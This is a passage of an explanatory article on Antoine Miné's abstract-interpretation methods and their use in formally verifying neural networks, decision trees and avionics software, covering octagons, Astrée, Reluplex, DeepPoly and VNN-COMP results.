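# Antoine Miné on the formal verification of machine learning by abstract interpretation

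## Antoine Miné and the standard set by aircraft software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, rather than testing it on examples. Antoine Miné, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne Université in Paris, designs methods that find such proofs automatically for ordinary software. In April 2021, he and Caterina Urban, a researcher at Inria (France's national institute for computer science) and the École normale supérieure, published *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, with Urban as first author. The review surveys ways of verifying models that learn their behaviour from data and compares them with the proofs that aircraft makers already obtain for conventional code, which Urban and Miné (2021) call a "golden standard". Airbus and the European Research Council paid for part of the work. Miné had helped build one of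 the tools behind the aircraft standard, the Astrée analyser, which Airbus runs on flight-control programs. He therefore knows what it takes to bring a proof method into an aircraft, but the standard used in the comparison is also partly his own work.

Miné's first results concern abstract domains, the kinds of simplified description an analyser computes with. Miné (2025), in *Bibliography*, lists two papers from 2001, the second of which introduced the octagon domain, and a doctoral thesis on the same family of domains, completed at École Polytechnique in December 2004. During those years he also worked on Astrée at the École normale supérieure, where he held a research post from the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He then moved to Sorbonne Université, where he leads the APR team at the LIP6 laboratory. Miné writes on his own page that his methods are "approximate in a provably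 sound way". He and Urban published several papers together in 2014 and 2015 on termination, or proving that a program eventually stops, and LIP6 lists another joint paper for 2026.

### What a verification tool has to give up

No tool can decide correctness for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules this out for any question about program behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, if a program P contains no division, a new program that runs P and then divides by zero will reach the division exactly when P finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program divides by zero could therefore always tell whether a program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

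A tool must therefore give up something, which Urban and Miné classify as automation, generality or completeness. Proof assistants such as Coq give up automation. They check every step of a proof, but a person has to find most of them. Deductive verifiers require less manual work, but the user must still write loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through a loop.

Model checking is automatic but less general. It visits every state of a finite model, which suits hardware well, and Intel has used it on its chips. For a large program, somebody must first build a model small enough to explore, and the proof then covers the model, not the program. Miné's own field, static analysis by abstract interpretation, is also automatic and works directly on large programs in real languages. Its analysers always terminate, but in exchange they sometimes fail to prove properties that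 are true.

Three terms describe these trade-offs. A method is *sound* if every property it declares proved is true. For example, an analyser that raises an alarm at each division whose divisor it cannot show to be non-zero is sound, because if it raises no alarm, the program cannot divide by zero. A tool that follows only the first ten passes of a loop and then declares the program safe is unsound, because an error may occur on the eleventh.

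A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its scope. For example, a model checker that visits every state of a lift controller is complete for that controller. If the doors never open between floors, the search will prove it.

A *false alarm* is a possible violation that a sound but incomplete method reports even though the property holds. For example, if x lies between −5 and 5, the divisor in 100 / (x·x + 1) is never below 1. But an analyser that multiplies the range [−5, 5] by itself, as if the two factors could differ, gets [−25, 25]. Adding 1 gives [−24, 26], which contains zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero.

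An analyser is trivially sound if it raises an alarm at every line and trivially complete if it approves every program, but neither is useful. In *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, Urban describes the outcome for the user of a sound static analyser as either "yes" or "unknown". An "unknown" may result from a real error or only from the imprecision of the analysis, so someone has to investigate.

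A tool's soundness may also be limited to part of a programming language, or to idealised arithmetic on real numbers. Urban and Miné accept such limits as long as the tool's makers state them.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in the late 1970s. It is a theory for computing with simplified descriptions of a program's behaviour that are guaranteed to include every real behaviour. To build such a description, one starts from an exact description of the program's behaviour and discards information in stages until a computer can handle what remains.

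The exact account of a program's behavior is the set of all its possible executions. Each execution is a sequence of states, and a state consists of the value of every variable and the current position in the code. The set of executions is usually infinite or far too large to list.

The first simplification discards the order of events. For each position in the code, it keeps only the set of states that some execution can reach there. That set is enough to determine exactly whether a bad state, such as a division by zero, can occur, but not to answer questions about order, such as whether the pump starts before the valve opens.

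The next one replaces each set of values with an interval. If x can be 1, 3 or 5 at some line, the analyser stores [1, 5]. An interval takes only two numbers to store, however many values x can have. But [1, 5] also contains 2 and 4, so the analyser must treat them as possible and can no longer prove that x is never 4.

From here the analyser works entirely on intervals, using rules such as

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

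[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

To handle loops, the analyser uses an operation called widening. Suppose i starts at 0 and grows by 1 while i < 100. Without widening, the analyser finds the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on at the top of the loop, and needs a hundred rounds to finish. If the loop has no fixed limit, the analysis might never finish. With widening, when a bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, here giving [0, +∞), and checks that another pass adds nothing new. A further pass that takes the test i < 100 into account then reduces the range to [0, 100].

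Soundness comes from one condition on every step. Write γ(a) for the set of real states that a description a covers, F for the effect of an instruction on real states, and F♯ for the analyser's version of that instruction. The condition is

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a))

This condition means that the analyser's result for an instruction includes everything the instruction can produce. If every step meets the condition, so does the whole analysis, and any property that holds throughout the final description holds in every real execution. Designers usually prove this on paper, so mistakes in the proof or bugs in the code remain possible. The designers of the Verasco analyser used a proof assistant instead, which Urban and Miné say takes a lot of effort.

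The number of false alarms depends on how the analyser describes the program's values. Suppose x lies in [0, 10] and the program sets y = x. An interval analyser records that y also lies in [0, 10]. To bound x − y, it applies the subtraction rule and gets [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], although the true value is always 0. If the program then divides by x − y + 1, which always equals 1, the analyser computes a range of [−9, 11] for the divisor and raises a false alarm because that range includes 0. The subtraction rule is correct and the intervals for x and y are as tight as possible, but two separate intervals cannot express that x and y are equal.

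The polyhedra domain, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published in 1978, can express that x and y are equal. It stores linear inequalities between variables, here 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, and the last two imply x − y = 0. But a polyhedron may need any number of inequalities, while an interval analyser stores only two numbers per variable, and the computation polyhedra require can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Miné's octagons, which store only relations between pairs of variables, fall between intervals and polyhedra in precision and in the computation they require.

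### How Airbus proves its software

Aircraft software needs approval from certification authorities, who judge it by an international standard, DO-178. For decades manufacturers complied by running large test campaigns and having people review one another's designs and code. In *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 account of practice at Airbus, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70% of development costs and rising.

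Airbus had begun to bring formal tools into this process in 2001, as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report. The rules followed ten years later, with the revision DO-178C and its supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). Since then, a manufacturer can offer a proof where it once had to offer tests or reviews. The method must be sound. *Relation to safety standards*, by AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, quotes the requirement that an analysis "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A proof about source code also counts for the binary that runs on the aircraft only if the manufacturer certifies the compilation.

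Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as divisions by zero, arithmetic overflows and accesses outside an array. The project began in November 2001, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Two years later Astrée proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took an hour and twenty minutes on a desktop PC. By the time of the review, Astrée could handle programs of up to a few million lines with very few false alarms, and it combined over 40 abstract domains, each specialised for one aspect of the code.

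The low number of alarms matters as much as the size of the programs. If an analyser raises one false alarm per hundred operations, a program with 100,000 operations leaves engineers a thousand cases to settle by hand. Astrée's designers reached zero alarms on the A340 partly by giving up some generality. The tool accepted only C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and its designers built in facts about control software, such as how digital filters behave. ANR's *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency, links the absence of false alarms to this kind of specialisation. The standard that Urban and Miné apply to machine learning was therefore reached on one family of programs, for which researchers spent years building suitable domains.

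Airbus uses Frama-C to check that its C code computes the right results, which the absence of crashes does not guarantee. An engineer writes a contract for each C function, stating what must hold when it starts and what will hold when it ends. Frama-C turns the code and the contract into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. Urban and Miné report that the solver settles 95% of the obligations automatically. The Airbus paper they rely on, by Brahmi and colleagues, gives 95% as the target and about 90% as the actual result, after engineers have supplied the loop invariants. Later figures are better, but they count functions rather than obligations. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues,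 2019) describes three new products with 3,315 C functions. Engineers proved 98.5% of these and tested the rest. One function in ten needed a hand-written loop invariant, and 2.3% needed a person to finish some of the proofs.

The last of the main tools is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof, written in Coq, that the binary it produces behaves as the source code does, as long as the source has no undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for operations, such as dividing by zero, after which the program may do anything.

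Each of these tools makes assumptions that it does not check, and Airbus uses the other tools to check them. Suppose a function writes 1 through a pointer p, then writes 2 through a pointer q, and its contract promises that p still points to a 1. That is true only if p and q point to different places in memory. Frama-C assumes that they do, and also that pointers are valid and nothing overflows, because its proofs then succeed far more often. Astrée analyses the whole program and proves that these assumptions hold wherever another part of the program calls the function. Frama-C also treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, and another analyser, Fluctuat, proves that the rounding errors are small enough to justify this. CompCert assumes that the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also proves. CompCert then ensures that everything Astrée and Frama-C have proved about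 the source also holds for the binary.

Urban and Miné conclude from this choice of tools that a method for safety-critical software should be automatic and sound, including for floating-point computations. Neural networks also use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can cause large errors. In an example from the École Normale Supérieure, a program takes x = 1,125,899,973,951,488, stores x + 1 and x − 1 as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and subtracts the second from the first. The answer should be 2, but the machine prints 134,217,728. Near x, 32-bit floating-point numbers lie 134,217,728 apart, and x falls exactly halfway between two of them, so x + 1 rounds up and x − 1 rounds down. A proof that assumed real-number arithmetic would have certified that the program prints 2.

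### What there is to prove about a learned model

Certification rules expect a predictable development process in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Urban and Miné point out that training a model is highly non-deterministic, and that the trained model has only probabilistic guarantees, which depend on the training data. It is also hard to specify what a model should do. The C standard defines the errors that Astrée must prove absent, but no document defines which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Most research has settled on a narrower property that can be stated exactly, and has studied it mainly on one kind of model.

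That model is the ReLU network. It passes a list of input numbers x through n layers. Each layer multiplies by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a vector of learned constants b and, except in the last layer, replaces every negative result with zero:

x₀ = x

xᵢ = max(0, Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, n − 1

f(x) = Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ

The function max(0, ·) is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). In a classifier, f(x) holds one score per class, and the predicted class C(x) is the one with the highest score.

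An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, for instance a photograph in which a few imperceptible changes of brightness turn one answer into another. Local robustness rules such examples out around one chosen input x. It requires that the answer stay the same for all inputs within a given distance ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, C(x′) = C(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input number, so the condition allows every pixel to shift by up to ε at once. Testing cannot cover all the resulting images. Even if each pixel in a small image of 28 by 28 pixels could only go down by ε, stay the same or go up by ε, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ images to test, which is a 375-digit number.

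An interval analyser can cover all the allowed inputs in a single pass, because they are described by one interval [xₖ − ε, xₖ + ε] per pixel. To prove robustness, it has to show that the score of the original class c stays above that of every other class j, that is, f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every allowed input x′. This subtraction has the same difficulty as x − y, because both scores depend on the same pixels and separate intervals do not record this shared dependence.

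## Complete and incomplete methods for verifying trained models

Urban and Miné divide the methods for verifying neural networks into complete and incomplete ones. When a property is false, a complete method generally supplies a counterexample, an input that violates the property. In 2021, complete methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Incomplete methods took at most a few minutes on networks with thousands of neurons, but they raised false alarms.

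### A network with two inputs

A made-up network, small enough to check by hand, shows where the difference comes from. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

Suppose that safety requires y < 2.5.

Interval analysis gives the range [−2, 2] for both h₁ and h₂. Each ReLU output is then in [0, 2], so y ≤ 4. This bound is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1.

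A tighter analysis keeps a link between each ReLU's input and its output. On [−2, 2] the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so

ReLU(h) ≤ (h + 2)/2

Together with ReLU(h) ≥ 0 and ReLU(h) ≥ h, this line encloses the graph in a triangle. Adding the upper bounds for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (h₁ + 2)/2 + (h₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Here x₂ cancels, which intervals could not achieve. But 3 is still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved.

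The third way is to treat each ReLU as a switch and go through the cases:

- If both are on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.
- If both are off, y = 0.

The true maximum is therefore 2 and the property holds. Of the three analyses, only the case split proves it.

A ReLU needs to be split into on and off cases only if its input can be either positive or negative in the region under study, and n such ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases. If an analyser can show that a ReLU's input h always lies in [0.3, 2], that ReLU is always on and needs no split.

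A solver can also skip cases by computing bounds as it goes. Suppose it splits on h₁ first. If h₁ ≤ 0, then y = ReLU(h₂) ≤ 2, and it doesn't need to split on h₂. If h₁ ≥ 0, the triangle for h₂ still allows y = 3, so it must also split on h₂, which makes three cases in total instead of four. This procedure is called branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues showed in 2018 that several earlier complete methods are instances of it.

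### Writing a network as constraints

Most complete methods hand the search to a general solver or a modified one. For an SMT solver, the kind of program that Frama-C relies on, the user writes down the network together with the *opposite* of the property:

−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = max(0, h₁), a₂ = max(0, h₂)

a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5

Any values that satisfy every line are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. All the lines are linear except the two with max, which make the problem hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

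The other common encoding is a mixed integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables may take only whole values. Each ReLU gets a variable δ that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. If h lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints on the output a are

0 ≤ a ≤ u·δ

h ≤ a ≤ h − l·(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces a = h, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, and the largest y is 2.

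If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ h + 2 − 2δ. Adding these and dividing by 2 gives a ≤ (h + 2)/2, which is the upper side of the triangle. So the exact encoding reduces to the triangle when the switches no longer have to be fully on or off. MILP solvers use this easier problem to get bounds, and split on δ where the bounds are too loose.

Urban and Miné report that in tests of MIPVerify, a MILP tool by Tjeng and colleagues, running time depended more on the number of ReLUs the tool could not fix in advance than on the size of the network. A large network with a tiny allowed change to its input can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a wide input region.

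### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have compared complete methods mainly on neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's lookup table took up over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing it with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and recommends the one with the lowest score.

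Urban and Miné give these networks six hidden layers "with 300 neurons each", which is six times too many. Katz and colleagues count 300 ReLUs in a whole network, or 50 per layer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists about 13,000 parameters for the same networks. This fits six layers of 50 neurons, which have 13,305 weights and constants, while six layers of 300 would have about 455,000.

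Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints. It keeps a value for every variable, temporarily lets some constraints fail, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

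Even so, the proofs took a long time. One property says that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Another property took 50 hours and 548,496 splits on a single network, though this was far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations. On 35 networks, Reluplex also found counterexamples to the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option in a similar situation. The researchers later decided that the fault was in the specification and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

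ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, was on average 200 times faster on these networks, according to Urban and Miné. It cuts the input region into smaller boxes and analyses each one, rather than splitting ReLUs. In the two-input example, cutting the input square into 25 squares with sides of 0.4 lets plain intervals prove y ≤ 2.4 on every piece. ReluVal usually needs fewer cuts than plain intervals would because, where it can, it expresses neurons as linear formulas in the inputs, and it cuts along the input that most influences the output.

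This works well with five inputs, since halving the range of each gives only 32 boxes, but doing the same for every pixel in a 28 by 28 image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Neurify, by the same group, splits on ReLUs instead and handled networks with over ten thousand hidden neurons. By the time of the review, another tool, nnenum, could settle all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

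### Carrying an abstract domain through the layers

Incomplete methods based on abstract interpretation treat the network as a program without loops. They start from a description of all allowed inputs, compute a description of the first layer's possible outputs, and continue layer by layer to the last. Gehr and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2018, with AI², a framework that could use intervals, polyhedra or zonotopes.

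A zonotope records how several quantities depend linearly on shared unknowns, each of which lies in [−1, 1]. The example starts with two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, and h₁ and h₂ are exact linear formulas in them. ReLU is not linear, so the analyser has to approximate it. DeepZ, a zonotope domain that Singh and colleagues designed for neural networks, encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a fresh unknown e for the position between them. On [−2, 2] this gives

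ReLU(h) = h/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with −1 ≤ e ≤ 1

The sum for the two neurons is y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The actual range is 0 to 2. The upper bound is the same as the triangle's, but the lower bound allows negative values, which a sum of two ReLUs cannot take.

DeepPoly, a later domain by Singh and colleagues, keeps lower and upper numeric bounds for each neuron, along with lower and upper linear bounds in terms of the neurons in the previous layer. For an undecided ReLU, the upper linear bound is the sloping upper side of the triangle, and the lower one is either 0 or h, whichever gives the smaller area. To bound y, DeepPoly replaces each neuron with its linear bounds, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. In the example, this gives 0 ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y lies in [0, 3].

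All these domains approximate each ReLU separately, so they lose the constraint h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which prevents h₁ and h₂ from both being large. In 2019 Singh and colleagues published k-ReLU, a framework that approximates groups of k neurons together. With k = 2 it would find the exact maximum of 2 in the example, but each group requires more computation.

Urban and Miné's figures for these methods come from image classifiers, trained mostly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). With zonotopes, AI² took less than ten seconds on average to verify local robustness for fully connected MNIST networks with up to 18,000 hidden neurons. DeepZ handled up to 88,500 hidden neurons within a few minutes, and DeepPoly was generally faster and often more precise. A version of DeepPoly for graphics processors (GPUs) handled up to 967,000 neurons. These figures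 show how large a network the analyses could finish on, but not what share of robust inputs they proved robust.

### How close the proven distance comes to the true one

Some incomplete methods return a distance instead of a "yes" or an "unknown". The robustness radius of an input is the largest distance within which the model's answer does not change, and a sound method never returns a distance above it. Urban and Miné write that the distances found by one such method, Fast-Lin, are two to three times larger than the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. If that were true, Fast-Lin would certify regions that contain adversarial examples.

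In the original paper, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported that Fast-Lin's certified distances were two to three times smaller than the exact values, not larger. They compared Fast-Lin with Reluplex on toy networks with 20 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin certified an average distance of 0.0309 on two-layer networks, where the exact value was 0.0777, and 0.0229 on three-layer networks, where the exact value was 0.0682. It was also over 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

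On larger networks nobody could compute the exact radius, so Weng and colleagues compared their result with the nearest adversarial example an attack program found. For two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.031 and the attack succeeded at 0.129. A third layer widened the gap to 0.022 against 0.148. The true radius lies between the two figures, and only the lower one is guaranteed to be safe.

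Weng and colleagues proved that, when distance is the sum of the changes to all inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP. Better approximations can still help on particular networks. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, describes existing linear and semidefinite relaxations as overly conservative and presents a tighter one, whose bounds often matched the exact solution in experiments.

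### Support vector machines and decision trees

Urban and Miné knew of only one verification method for support vector machines, SAVer, by Ranzato and Zanella. A support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Many use a kernel, a function that in effect maps the data into a space with far more dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate classes that it couldn't separate in the original space.

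With a kernel, the score is a sum of terms that all depend on the same inputs, and intervals lose this dependence, as they do in a neural network. SAVer therefore combines intervals with a restricted kind of zonotope that has one unknown per input. It proves local robustness for the most common kernels.

Intervals work much better for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as x₁ ≤ 3, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If x₁ lies in [2, 4], this test splits the range into [2, 3] and (3, 4], with no extra values in either part. Since each test involves one variable, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, which intervals describe exactly. In the small neural network, by contrast, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts the square of inputs along a diagonal, so neither part is a box.

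In practice people mostly use ensembles, which combine the answers of many trees. An input can reach a given combination of leaves, one from each tree, only if their boxes overlap, and the overlap is also a box. Intervals therefore remain exact, and an analyser that refines its boxes far enough is complete. Silva, another tool by Ranzato and Zanella, works this way. However, the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

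SMT solvers can also verify ensembles, but published results suggest that they scale less well. Sato and colleagues found their SMT method practical for fewer than 200 trees with a depth below five, and each extra level of depth made it 10 to 100 times slower. VeriGB, an SMT tool by Einziger and colleagues, often needed more than ten minutes for MNIST ensembles of 100 trees with depths up to ten. Silva handled MNIST ensembles of up to 150 trees of depth ten. Its developers found it generally faster than VoTE, which also refines boxes, but they did not test it against the SMT tools, so its advantage over them is inferred from separate experiments with different models. Moreover, Sato and colleagues were checking general output properties, which can involve much wider input regions than local robustness does.

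### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The figures from the 2021 review are now out of date, and the division between complete and incomplete methods has become less sharp. Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which was held for the seventh time in Lisbon in 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the competition aims to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively, and the organisers run every tool on standard hardware.

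In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third out of seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. Under a second scoring rule, which allowed for tiny numerical differences in counterexamples, it scored the maximum 1,600 points, so no other tool did better on any of the 16 main benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on a branch-and-bound search that uses GPUs to compute linear bounds of the kind used by Fast-Lin and DeepPoly. The incomplete method quickly bounds each case, and splitting the problem into cases makes the whole search complete.

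α,β-CROWN descends from CROWN, a generalisation of Fast-Lin. Where DeepPoly chooses between two fixed lower lines for each ReLU, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope step by step to get the best final bound. Its 2025 version also shrinks the input region during the search. The two-input example shows why that helps. Since y ≤ x₁ + 2, a violation with y ≥ 2.5 is possible only if x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the tool can discard the rest of the square. On what remains, h₁ and h₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], the triangles are narrower, and they give y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This proves the property without splitting a single ReLU. The developers report that the technique can cut the running time by more than half on some stability problems for neural network controllers.

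Of the top three tools, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, is closest to Miné's field. It is an abstract interpreter that uses several kinds of zonotope and splits inputs or ReLUs when the first analysis is inconclusive. It placed third on a machine without a GPU. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not ranked in 2025, although its team contributed a benchmark.

ACAS Xu is still in the competition, and each of its 186 problems now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Engineers can also run these checks from commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for the 2026 release of MATLAB.

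The largest network in the 2025 benchmarks was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not mean that any tool verified it for every input. The VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a proof about one pixel leaves far fewer ReLUs undecided. The totals are also weak evidence of performance on large networks. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems on the main benchmarks, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, but 1,080 of the problems set concerned two text classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons each.

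The type of network can limit verification more than its size. Vision transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU and are very hard to verify, so the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two shallow, narrow ones, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the robustness problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

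## Miné's techniques in neural network verification

Neural network verifiers took one technique directly from Miné, a 2004 method for proving properties of programs that use rounded arithmetic. DeepZ and DeepPoly both use it. The octagon domain has had less influence on the field, and the two-input network helps to show why. A 2019 neural network verifier used a third technique, symbolic propagation, in a form close to Miné's, but its developers did not cite his version. Besides the review, Miné himself co-wrote a 2020 paper on rejecting suspicious inputs while a neural network is running.

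### The octagon domain

Miné developed octagons from a simpler domain. In *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, he adapted a data structure from model checking that stores constraints of the form x − y ≤ c and ±x ≤ c. These constraints cannot bound the sum of two variables, which some proofs require. For example, if a program reads entry a of an array indexed from −m to m, an analyser must establish −a − m ≤ 0 to prove that a never falls below −m. Intervals cannot establish this either if m is unknown at the time of the analysis.

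Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, extended the method to all constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In two dimensions they enclose a shape with at most eight sides, which gives the domain its name. The extension works by doubling the variables. Each variable x gets a positive form x⁺, which stands for x, and a negative form x⁻, which stands for −x. Every octagon constraint then becomes a bound on a difference:

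x + y ≤ c becomes x⁺ − y⁻ ≤ c

x ≤ c becomes x⁺ − x⁻ ≤ 2c

For n program variables, the analyser stores the constants c in a 2n × 2n matrix, with ∞ wherever it has no constraint.

Some constraints follow from others without appearing in the matrix. If u − v ≤ c and v − w ≤ d, then u − w ≤ c + d. Finding the tightest constraint between every pair is the same problem as finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map, and a standard algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, solves it. For each doubled variable k in turn, the algorithm checks whether going through k shortens the route from i to j:

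mᵢⱼ ← min(mᵢⱼ, mᵢₖ + mₖⱼ)

This operation is called closure. Octagons also need a step that combines bounds on single variables, since x ≤ a and y ≤ b imply x + y ≤ a + b. For n variables, the matrix takes O(n²) memory and closure takes O(n³) time.

In tests on a 132,000-line avionics program, an early version of Astrée without octagons raised 363 alarms, even with its special domains for digital filters. Adding octagons reduced the alarms to six. It also cut the running time from 8,939 to 4,541 seconds, because the analysis of the main loop stabilized after 72 passes instead of 211.

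### Why verifiers use other domains

In the two-input network, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Both h₁ − x₂ and h₂ + x₂ equal x₁, so an octagon analyser records

h₁ − x₂ ≤ 1

h₂ + x₂ ≤ 1

Closure adds the two and finds h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2 when both ReLUs are on. In the other cases, the separate bounds on h₁ and h₂ already give y ≤ 2. The analyser keeps this bound even if it merges the two cases after each ReLU. The bound is the exact maximum of y, whereas DeepPoly and zonotopes only prove y ≤ 3.

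The advantage disappears with a third input. Let x₃ also lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

h₂ = x₁ − x₂ − x₃

The true maximum of y is now 3, reached when all three inputs are 1. An octagon constraint can involve only two variables, so the analyser has to bound the remaining inputs separately. It finds h₁ − x₂ = x₁ + x₃ ≤ 2 and h₂ + x₂ = x₁ − x₃ ≤ 2, and closure gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4. The first bound is reached only when x₃ = 1 and the second only when x₃ = −1. The final result is y ≤ 4.

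This loss of precision comes from the fast rule that Miné proposed for assignments, rather than from a limit of octagons themselves. The tightest octagon includes the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which implies y ≤ 3. But Miné's general method for finding the tightest octagon first carries out the assignment with polyhedra, which takes a lot of computation.

The same calculation works for any number of inputs, if h₁ adds all the inputs after x₁ and h₂ subtracts them. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784:

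| Inputs | True maximum of y | Intervals | Octagons with the fast rule | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 784 | 784 | 1,568 | 1,566 | 785 |

With 784 inputs, octagons are hardly better than intervals. DeepPoly stays within 1 of the true maximum because its linear formulas can each include every input, so x₂ to x₇₈₄ cancel. Zonotopes keep the same information.

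Octagons also take a lot of computation for the benefit they bring here. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, which has 4 million entries, and one closure takes about 8 billion steps. A modern computer can do that for a single layer, but a network has many layers, and the inputs need rows and columns too.

Miné met the same problem in the avionics program, which had about 10,000 global variables. Astrée divided them into roughly 2,400 small octagons of 2 to 42 variables each. This suits control software, where most variables are unrelated. But in a fully connected layer, each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so there is no obvious way to divide the neurons.

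Approximating a few ReLUs together, as the k-ReLU framework does, can still help. For a pair of neurons, the useful constraint may be one like h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which has the octagon form. However, Urban and Miné describe the framework without mentioning octagons, so this resemblance is not evidence that octagons influenced it.

### Proofs that survive rounding

Rounding errors, which can make a property proved for real numbers false on a machine, also depend on the order of operations. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and different software libraries and processors may add them in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

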